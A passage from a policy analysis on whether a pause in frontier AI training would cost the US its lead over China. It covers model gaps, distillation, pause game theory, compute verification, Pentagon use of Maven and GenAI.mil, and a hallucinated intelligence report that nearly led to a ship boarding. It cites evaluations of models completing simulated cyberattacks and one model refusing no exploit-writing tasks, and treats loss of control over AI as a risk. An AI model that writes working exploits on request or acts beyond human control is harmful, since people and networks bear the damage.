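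UK AISI warned that this might not continue, because in April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, did not match them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which few models from any country had done. In another test, of 41 flaws in browser software, the best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

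How far open models lag is only a proxy for how far China lags. Some open models are American, some Chinese models are closed, and a Chinese laboratory or the Chinese army may have a better model that it has not released. In 2026 the proxy was fairly good because the strongest open models were mostly Chinese, but estimates of how far open models lag vary. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, gave four to eight months in December 2025.

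By late November 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models may have been growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests it could reach nine months, because Chinese laboratories were finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to train on American models' output. That figure is a journalist's projection, but the article also cites an Epoch AI report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best American model then scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47. An earlier version of the index put GLM-5.3 only three points behind Claude Opus 5, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so the two differences are not comparable.

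### What six months would cost

Suppose the follower is L months behind, the leader pauses for P months, and the follower moves at a fraction r of its usual speed during the pause. The leader then restarts with a lead of L − rP months. A follower that is four months behind and keeps its full speed through a six-month pause ends up two months ahead (4 − 6 = −2). If half of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and that half stops, the follower gains only three months and the leader stays one month ahead (4 − 3 = 1).

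The effect of a pause depends heavily on the size of the lead. If the follower continues at full speed, a leader that stops for six months keeps one month of a seven-month lead, or eight months of a 14-month lead. Martell's warning that a six-month pause would end US leadership was therefore probably wrong when he gave it, but by the summer of 2026 it had become plausible, at least in cyber, where GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. A leader that runs at half speed for a year loses as much ground as one that stops for six months.

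The half-speed case somewhat understates how much ground the leader would lose, because the follower can keep copying the leader's already released models until it catches up. A follower four months behind would close the gap in four months at full speed. Copying can't take it past the leader, so it would spend the last two months of the pause at half speed and end one month ahead.

Other simplifications make a pause look more damaging to the leader than it would be. The follower might slow down once it had nobody in front to show what works. The paused laboratories could buy chips and do research in the meantime, and would then restart faster than before. The estimates of the gap also compare release dates. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely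 have much better models in-house. If so, the real lead is longer than the published estimates. A government deciding on a pause could ask the American companies what unreleased models they have, but it would have to guess what the Chinese companies have.

### How much Chinese laboratories copy

The distillation that Amodei wants to restrict lets a laboratory copy much of a rival's closed model without stealing it. The laboratory sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers and any visible reasoning. This saves much of the expense of finding out what a good answer looks like.

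In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Sebastian Elbaum (2026) says he believes that distillation has done a great deal to narrow the gap between American and Chinese models. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the gap on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of different models' answers, fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. But the gap would have fallen in the same way if the Chinese laboratories had improved by their own efforts, so the figure does not measure how much they copied.

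Interconnects doubts that distillation explains Z.ai's progress. Z.ai attributes the gains of GLM-5.3 to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A laboratory can't obtain the tasks, or the systems that run them, by recording a rival's answers. This is a good argument about the latest gains, but it doesn't show how much a laboratory relied on a rival's answers earlier to make a model good enough to benefit from this training. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

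If Chinese progress slows sharply after autumn 2026, it will be hard to say whether obstacles to copying American models or tighter chip rules caused it. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and DeepSeek was reportedly having trouble because American models now reveal less of their reasoning. A slowdown after these changes alone would suggest that copying had been important. But the US Commerce Department also tightened its rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips.

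Nobody knows r, so the "half" in the calculation is only an illustration. If copying matters a great deal, keeping new models private would hurt a copier more than a halt to training would, since a halt leaves the existing models online. Elbaum recommends a partial version, giving the Pentagon a period of exclusive access to a new model with breakthrough capabilities before the public gets it, though this would not reassure anyone who fears the models themselves.

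### Two games

Whether a government should expect its rival to pause also depends on whether the two are in a prisoner's dilemma or in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Suppose two states score 3 each if both pause and 1 each if both race, and a state that pauses alone scores 0. If racing alone scores 4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

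Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner may lose control of what it builds. This is the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. With these scores, pausing is at least as good as racing if the rival is at least 50% likely to pause.

Several beliefs can move a state from one game to the other. The most obvious is how likely it thinks it is to lose control. If a state scores 4 for racing alone successfully and 0 for losing control, racing alone is worth less than 3 once the chance of losing control exceeds one in four. If losing control is a catastrophe that scores −4, the threshold falls to one in eight.

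A state that expects more from victory will accept more risk. If winning alone is worth 10 and losing control is worth 0, the chance of losing control has to exceed 70 percent before pausing together looks better. President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is close to this position. Stanley's remark also fits the first game, in which pausing alone is the worst outcome.

The result of pausing alone also depends on the size of the lead. The score of 0 assumes that the state falls badly behind, but a state with a 14-month lead would still be ahead after a six-month pause. If pausing alone scores 1 for such a state in the second game, pausing is at least as good as racing whatever the rival does. The United States was probably closer to this position in 2023, when its officials rejected a pause, than in 2026, when its companies began to ask for a slowdown.

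The two states may also judge the risks of racing differently. If American leaders fear losing control of AI and Chinese leaders do not, China will race in any case, and the United States, knowing this, will race too. Avoiding a race therefore requires each government both to fear losing control and to believe that the other shares that fear.

Talks can help in the second game, because each side mostly needs reassurance. In the first game, a promise to pause is worthless unless breaking it is punished. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and the penalty takes away F points. Cheating is then worth 4 − dF on average, which is less than 3 only if dF is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be more than 2 points, or twice what a state gains by cheating. With poor inspectors, the penalty would have to be much harsher.

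### What the Chinese army buys and what Beijing regulates

Most of the public evidence on generative AI in the Chinese armed forces comes from procurement notices, patents and research papers. In June 2025 the security company Recorded Future concluded from such records that the People's Liberation Army had probably bought generative AI and adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. In October 2025 Reuters found references to DeepSeek in about a dozen of that year's military tenders, and to Alibaba's Qwen in only one.

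A tender shows what a unit wanted, which may differ from what it received, and the most secret purchases are unlikely to appear in public. The records are still good evidence that the Chinese army is interested in generative AI and works with models it can download. Chinese officers would still have those models if American training halted, and could keep adapting them throughout a pause.

Chinese companies and their government would largely determine whether China kept training larger models. Beijing has regulated generative AI since August 2023, but that year's rules covered services offered to the Chinese public, exempted models that developers kept to themselves, and did not limit how powerful a model could be. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later Presidents Xi Jinping and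 Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders evidently take some of the risks seriously, but none of these steps required a laboratory to slow down.

The Chinese company Z.ai has shown some restraint. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the numbers needed to run the model privately, because of the cybersecurity risk. Z.ai had already trained the model and was delaying its release. The previous model, GLM-5.2, refused no requests in ten CAISI tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws.

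Sherman was therefore probably right that China would carry on if the United States stopped alone. Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to continue, and DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips to depend less on American ones. But this is weak evidence about a joint pause, because a state in the second game would also race until it had good reason to think that its rival would stop.

### How a pause could be checked

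Training a large model takes many chips, a lot of electricity and a building to house the chips, all of which inspectors could look for. How much they could find depends on where the limit is set. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip in 2023, can do about 10^15 operations per second in theory and perhaps 4 × 10^14 in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips for a month or 1,000 chips for more than nine months.

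Inspectors could start by counting chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments could require them to record each sale and then check where the chips are. This would be easier for new chips than for those already sold. A count of the chips inside China would also miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice Tom's Hardware calls an open secret. Inspectors would have to add up computing power rather than just count chips, because by the article's figures Nvidia's newest chip can do more than ten times as many operations per second as Huawei's next one. They would also have to include chips that China makes itself.

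Electricity use gives a rougher check. With cooling, 10,000 H100s draw perhaps 14 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. A training run that needed a hundred times the computing those chips do in a month would draw about 1,400 megawatts for a month or 140 for ten months, which is much harder to hide from satellites and grid records. Watching power use might reveal an attempt to train the largest possible model, but not the training of one like Kimi K2 Thinking. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train that model, 1,000 H100s could have done it in about four months. A limit low enough to stop the best Chinese models of 2025 would be the hardest kind to enforce.

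Inspections of data centres could fill some of the gap. Chips or their software could log how much computation the chips do, and a laboratory could save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick a stretch of training between two copies, have the laboratory repeat it on machines the inspectors trust, and check that the result matched the later copy. If the logs showed much more computation than the declared training and ordinary use could explain, the laboratory would have to account for the rest.

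Researchers have proposed versions of all these methods, but no rival governments are known to have tried them on each other. It is especially unclear whether inspectors could tell training from ordinary use. Both can run on the same chips, and much of reinforcement learning consists of a model answering questions and attempting tasks, as it does for customers. If Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 is typical, this kind of training is becoming more important, so the distinction will get harder to draw. Inspectors would also have to find undeclared sites, and both armies would have to let foreigners near computers that may hold secret work.

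An agreement that banned only the largest training runs, where cheating is easiest to detect, might still be worth having. But the larger the runs it allowed, the less it would address the concerns of people who think existing models are already dangerous.

### The talks with Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September 2026 summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. After Trump and Xi met, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

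According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the dialogue covers the risks and benefits of the technology, and the channel is meant to stop a serious incident from escalating. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel before the summit, said in November that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying the two countries expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He did not list limits on training among the subjects.

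Specialists expect a narrow arrangement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Such an incident could resemble the Hugging Face break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations currently allow. He believes any cooperation is harder because China, though behind, is close enough to think it can catch up.

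An incident channel would be much more limited than an agreement to pause, but it requires some of the same groundwork. Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Technical staff would probably have to run the channel. Governments would need similar reports and staff to verify a pause, and the first real incident would show each whether the other tells the truth when the truth is embarrassing.

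## Whether newer models make armed forces stronger

A lead of four or seven months matters to an army only if the newest model lets it do something that a slightly older one could not. Officials usually argue that it does with figures comparing units' work before and after they started using AI. Such figures can show that having a language model is better than having none. The military disadvantage of a pause, however, depends on how older and newer models compare in the same job, and the figures that Pentagon officials quoted in 2026 include no such comparison.

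### From Task Force Lima to GenAI.mil

Task Force Lima spent a year studying where generative AI might help the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* reports that the group analysed hundreds of tasks and sorted them into 15 areas, including command and control, financial management and health records.

CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) describes many promising uses and several obstacles. The models hallucinated, had security weaknesses and were hard to test. The Defense Department was short of skilled people, and even its most advanced pilot projects could not get enough computing power. It also bought and approved software under rules written for hardware. A better model might hallucinate less, but it would not fix the shortages or the rules.

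In December 2024 the CDAO closed the task force and set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to test promising uses and spread the ones that worked. The Pentagon planned to spend $100 million on the first efforts, including $35 million on four pilots in 90-day rounds. By the end of July 2025 it had also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reports that the Pentagon announced on 9 February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT. But Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that staff got access to ChatGPT and Grok only on 31 August, almost seven months later. The portal is for unclassified work, some of it sensitive.

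Stanley reported that the number of users rose from about 80,000 to as many as two million a week. The portal passed a million users in its first two months, too soon for a new generation of models to explain the early growth. The department had given its staff permission to use the software and an easy way to reach it.

The two million also include people who use the portal very little. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) puts heavier users at about a quarter of the weekly total. A count of users also does not measure whether their work improved. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, early users praised the portal for writing memos, slides and award packages, but some doubted that it was a "military force multiplier".

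### How Maven turns sensor data into a target

The Maven Smart System does more obviously military work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, gives the fullest public description. Together with other published accounts, it suggests a process that runs roughly like this:

1. Satellites, drones, radars, intercepted communications and written reports feed data into the system. US Central Command's version used 179 sources in 2024.
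2. Computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in images, find possible targets in the pictures and put a yellow box around each. Analysts check the labels.
3. The software puts these detections on a shared map with other intelligence, including the positions of friendly forces and civilians.
4. The system compares the detections with military databases and produces a list of possible targets, which commanders can sort by type and rank by importance. Intelligence staff also keep lists of places that forces must not strike, such as schools.
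5. An algorithm suggests which aircraft or other weapons could hit a target, comparing their distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. A military lawyer advises the commander. A person must select the target under Pentagon policy, and an operator can then order the strike from the same screen.
7. Sensors show the damage, and the system can produce a new list.

Most of these steps do not need a language model. Palantir adds one through a separate software layer, its Artificial Intelligence Platform, through which Claude became available on classified networks after a partnership announced in November 2024. In Palantir's demonstrations, an analyst types a question about the battlefield in plain English, and the assistant retrieves information and proposes courses of action. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*) that Maven can also search large collections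 of intelligence reports and draft summaries. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that language models can search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time.

Published accounts differ on how much Claude contributed to the target list. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Claude and Maven together could generate lists and rank them by strategic importance. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on that does not recommend targets directly but helps other parts of Maven work together.

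These accounts may be compatible. An officer could ask Claude for the ten most important missile batteries, and Claude could take the candidates and their coordinates from other software. The officer would see a chatbot producing a target list, but computer vision and older databases would have found most of the targets. A newer language model might interpret the request or sort the results better, but it would not increase what satellites can detect.

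### What the figures compare

Most published results come from people who built, bought or ran the tools. The usual baseline is the same kind of work done without the tools.

| Result | Source of the figure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours | CSIS | A tenth as many before Maven |
| About 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours | Kane and Chaudhry | Less than half the tempo at the start of the 2003 Iraq invasion |
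| Targeting cell of about 20 people | Assessment of Army exercises in 2023–24, quoted by CSIS | More than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war |
| Army cyber workflow in 15 hours | Capt. Ryan Hetrick, whose team built the tool, in MeriTalk | 100 hours |
| Incident report in 90 seconds | Hetrick again | About 20 minutes |

The two comparisons for the first day in Iran are hard to reconcile. If 1,000 targets was a little more than double the tempo of 2003, American forces were already striking several hundred a day before Project Maven existed. The tenfold figure probably describes how many targets staff could find and process in a day, not how many they struck. Forces in 2003 could strike targets faster than staff could find them because planners had months to prepare their list.

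The pace of strikes fell after the first day in 2026, which suggests that planners may also have had a long time to prepare that day's target list. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, or about 410 a day after the first day. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, so the average for the remaining 26 days was about 290 a day.

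According to a book on Project Maven cited by Kane and Chaudhry, the programme can now handle 5,000 targets a day. If so, finding targets did not limit most of the campaign. Aircraft, munitions and a shrinking supply of worthwhile targets are more likely limits, and a better language model would help little with any of them. Stanley himself said the war had shown a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

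The best public estimate of how much the language model contributed comes from an unnamed NGA official, whom CSIS quotes from the same book. The official said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. A force that processed 100 targets a day could then process 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with both. On those numbers, American forces could have processed the first day's targets in Iran without Claude. But the estimate comes from one official at an agency that ran part of the programme, and it compares having a language model with having none, rather than a newer model with an older one.

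The saving in staff is more impressive, and most of it probably came from older kinds of AI and from putting the data in one place. The 18th Airborne Corps was matching the 2003 targeting cell with about 20 people in exercises before Claude reached classified networks. (Some accounts apply the figure of 20 people to the Iran war, but it seems to come from these exercises.)

Israel's experience also suggests that armed forces can speed up targeting without a language model. Tech Brew cites a former Israeli chief of staff who said that one AI system used in Gaza could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. Israel was already using that system in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. In the 2026 war, Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 Iranian targets by 11 March, and sources told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Israeli forces also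 used Maven.

Neither country's count measures how much closer the strikes brought it to winning. Defense One cites The Economist's Shashank Joshi, who saw "operational excellence" in the American campaign but nothing that linked the targets to the aims of the war. The White House's total of more than 13,000 includes over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 industrial ones, and destroying a target of one kind may do much more to win the war than destroying one of the other. Striking faster makes an army stronger only if it picks the right targets, and one of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school.

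### Which model was it?

In June 2026, Stanley made the most direct official claim that continued training matters in war. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that in a court filing he credited xAI's Grok with helping US forces deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in the first four days in Iran. He called this "a testament to the greatly increased operational efficiency" that the government version of Grok made possible. He added that the department would be less able to "keep pace with adversaries" if xAI could not keep improving Grok.

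Stanley did not explain how Grok was used in the strikes. He made the statement to support the government's attempt to dismiss a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to emphasise Grok's contribution. CSIS, writing after the campaign began, says that Anthropic had powered Maven's language features until then. Different units may have used different models. But if the strikes can serve as evidence for either Claude or Grok, they are poor evidence that the department needs the next version of either.

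According to Pentagon figures reported by Breaking Defense, peak daily use rose by 4,425 percent during the campaign, to about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This is convincing evidence that staff wanted the tools, but it does not show what they gained from them. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war.

### Hours saved on paperwork and cyber work

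Hetrick gave more specific figures. His team built an agent with cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division, working in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and cut the time one workflow took by 85 percent. It also built a tool that writes short incident reports for the White House's World Cup task force. The savings may well be real, but Hetrick was reporting on his own team, and MeriTalk's account gives no error rates. Some of the time saved may also have come from studying the workflow closely for the first time and removing unnecessary steps.

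In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026), Emil Michael claims an even larger saving, saying that AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He was describing a typical case, apparently without a formal measurement. Another official said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years, but this was the team's own opinion of its work.

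A model can draft 40 pages much faster than a person can check them. If the five hours leave out some of the checking, or if staff check less carefully than before, part of the time saved reflects a loss of quality. The department could test this by giving readers old and new reports without saying which is which.

### The best model or the widest use

Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, argue that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. Radha Plumb ran the CDAO when it closed Task Force Lima, and Michael Horowitz is a political scientist and former Pentagon official. They complain that the Pentagon runs pilot projects with impressive results but then fails to spread them.

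In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argued that an armed force's ability to adopt an innovation depends on whether it can afford the innovation and reorganise itself enough to use it. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the American and Japanese navies had built more effective carrier fleets by the Second World War. They had worked out how to fight with aircraft as the main weapon, while the British still saw aircraft mostly as support for battleships.

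Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). A technology with uses almost everywhere, such as electricity, takes decades to spread. Ding argues that the country that spreads it across the most industries benefits most, even if another country invented it or makes the best version. Spreading it takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. If the same holds for armed forces, an army with a good model in every headquarters would beat one with a slightly better model in a few.

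Stanley's own account of the department's problems mostly fits this view. According to MeriTalk, he said in September that much of its data sits in old systems that modern software cannot easily read, and lacks machine-readable labels showing what the data are and who may see them. Policy was another obstacle. Defense One reports that going from inviting proposals to getting permission to run software on a military network "could be 18 months". Stanley also said the most successful organisations were changing how they worked, not just automating what they already did.

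The Pentagon's priority projects, which missed their July deadline for first demonstrations, may have had the same trouble. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department has said nothing publicly about the projects' progress. American companies released several more capable models between January and July, so a shortage of new models probably does not explain the delay. But some demonstrations may have taken place in secret.

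Stanley said America's allies were behind because they lacked the resources, experience and scale of the United States. Many of them can buy the same commercial models, and some already use Maven, so they should be much closer if access to the best model decided military strength. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* gives Ukraine as a counter-example to Stanley's emphasis on scale, because Ukrainian forces have gained an advantage from cheap autonomous systems that they adapt every few weeks. Their drones depend little on the largest language models, but their success shows how much an army can gain from modest technology by changing it quickly.

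### When the best model matters

The diffusion argument is weaker for jobs that an older model cannot do. An agent that plans a campaign or breaks into a network has to complete many steps in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p and one failure ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 50-step job in about 8 percent of attempts, compared with about 61 percent for one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time. Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, so the formula is too simple, but it shows how a small improvement in accuracy per step can make a useless agent useful.

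GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best American models by other measures, but it completed fewer than half as many steps as they did in UK AISI and CAISI's simulated cyberattack. A small advantage also matters more in cyber operations than in office work. A memo 2 percent worse than a Chinese officer's does no harm, but an opponent looking for the same weaknesses may find a flaw first and use it to enter a network.

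A better model can also make adoption easier. It may require less staff training and fewer specially built tools, and it might help engineers rewrite the old data systems that Stanley complained about. His office is already trying AI to speed up security approvals. Horowitz and Ding's theories allow for this, since anything that makes a technology cheaper to use helps it spread. But people still have to approve a model's access to a secret network and decide which data it may read.

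Plumb and Horowitz would probably not welcome the use of their argument in favour of a pause, since they end by saying that it is time to "push the go button—not to slow down". But they want to speed up adoption, which could continue while laboratories stopped training larger models. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to bans like the Space Force's in 2023, but a much weaker one to the halt that the open letter requested.

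### Which gains would a six-month pause have delayed?

If laboratories pause for six months and then resume at their old speed, the models due during the pause and every later model may arrive up to six months late. Whether this would delay a particular military gain depends on whether a model six months older could have produced it.

The pause proposed in 2023 would not have stopped anything in military use at the time, because the armed forces had no leading language model on their secret networks, as Sankar complained to the Senate. The pause would have ended that September, more than a year before Claude reached classified networks. Soldiers might then have received a version about half a year older than the one they got.

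If laboratories had paused development from the end of August 2025 until the Iran war began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon would still have had the models available by August, including GPT-5 and the existing versions of Claude. CSIS does not say which version Maven used in the war. If it was an older one, which is quite possible on a classified network, the pause would have changed nothing. If it was newer, staff would have lost whatever the newer version added to their searches and summaries. In either case, the pause would not have affected computer vision or the shared map.

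A pause would probably not have prevented most of the office gains either. Models could draft memos and summarise documents well before GenAI.mil opened, and the Army built its recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, around a collection of approved procedures. The delay in bringing ChatGPT to the portal was longer than a six-month pause. But the department can move faster with a supplier it already uses, as it did when it integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its release. If that speed becomes normal, a pause in training models will delay more of the improvements that reach its staff.

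Hetrick's cyber workflow is harder to judge because it may depend on the kind of long task at which newer models have improved most. The Pentagon could easily check this by having a unit repeat the same work with the current model and with one six months older, using the same people and tools, and recording the time taken and the errors. If the older model needed 17 hours instead of 15, a pause would have made little difference to that unit. If it needed 60 hours, or failed, Stanley would have much better evidence than he offered in court.

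The clearest case of a military gain that depended on a new model is finding software flaws, which NSA officials said would be far harder without Mythos. Mythos was released in April, but an American pause from January to July would have delayed it until after the release of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone could download. GLM-5.2 was about as good at short hacking tasks as an American model from February. The NSA could therefore have spent part of that summer defending military networks with a model no better than one available to any attacker, unless Chinese progress had slowed without new American models to copy.

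## Whether the models are reliable enough for military decisions

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to produce the report, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

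The story rests on four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, all four said that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of the four called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, but an official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

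### From a cargo list to a boarding party

If CNN's sources are right, the error passed through six stages, and someone could have caught it at nearly every one.

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot's answer drew on public information and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and named the wrong cargo. The analyst could have looked for the passage in the original documents that supported this answer.
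3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. A colleague could have reviewed the evidence before the report went out, or the analyst could have stated in it that a chatbot had identified the cargo.
4. The report circulated across the military, and officials treated it as ordinary intelligence. Any of them could have asked how the analyst knew.
5. Commanders planned to intercept the ship, and aircraft took off. A rule that nobody boards a foreign ship on the strength of one unconfirmed report would have stopped them.
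6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned how the analyst had produced it, and called off the boarding.

The third stage probably did the most damage. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that decision-makers are used to trusting documents in this format. They normally take the format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the sources, but here a program could produce it without anyone weighing them.

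It also made the later checks less useful. If three people check a claim independently and each misses one error in five, all three will miss the same error less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But if all three read only the finished report, they are likely to miss the same things, so the third reader adds little.

Accounts differ on the second stage. Most say the chatbot combined the public and secret material, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it both. An analyst who had chosen the documents would have known where to look for the mistake. If the chatbot did the searching, the analyst may not have known which documents it had used. The analyst seems more likely to have used a government tool than a commercial one, since putting secret intercepts into a public chatbot would be a serious security breach.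 That may make little difference to accuracy, because the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", according to a former senior official who spoke to CNN.

People found the error and nobody boarded the ship, so the safeguards arguably worked. But people looked closely only when the operation was about to begin, and the published accounts mention no routine procedure that made them look. One of CNN's sources said similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Without a count of those cases, nobody can say how often such an error gets through.

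Officials told CNN there is no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce, and that the tools put analysts under pressure to publish faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several sources also said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Analysts could check more carefully without a pause in AI development, but checking would take some of the time the Pentagon wants AI to save.

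### Why models guess

CNN's source called the ship error a kind of hallucination, though a chatbot could also have misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest. Many parts for nuclear equipment also have ordinary industrial uses.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns patterns from large amounts of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. But birthdays don't, so a model that has seen a stranger's birthday once or never can only produce a plausible date. The paper shows that such a model will state falsehoods at least roughly twice as often as it errs in the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

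Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and p is the chance of being right, a guess earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. An army could set a higher penalty for questions about nuclear cargo than for questions about parking permits.

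Later training based on ratings can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so this training can make a model sound surer without making it more accurate. This strengthens Martell's worry about trust, because a detailed, fluent answer is a much poorer sign of knowledge in a language model than in a person.

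*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Because the proof covers all possible inputs, it doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong about the inputs an army's analysts actually use. There is also evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well which answers are likely to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Developers can use those estimates to make models decline to answer more often.

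### Error rates in 2026

Defence writers often quote error rates from older models. In August 2026, for example, Kane and Chaudhry cited a test called HalluLens, in which models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, the models invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. Those results date from April 2025, and companies have since replaced the models.

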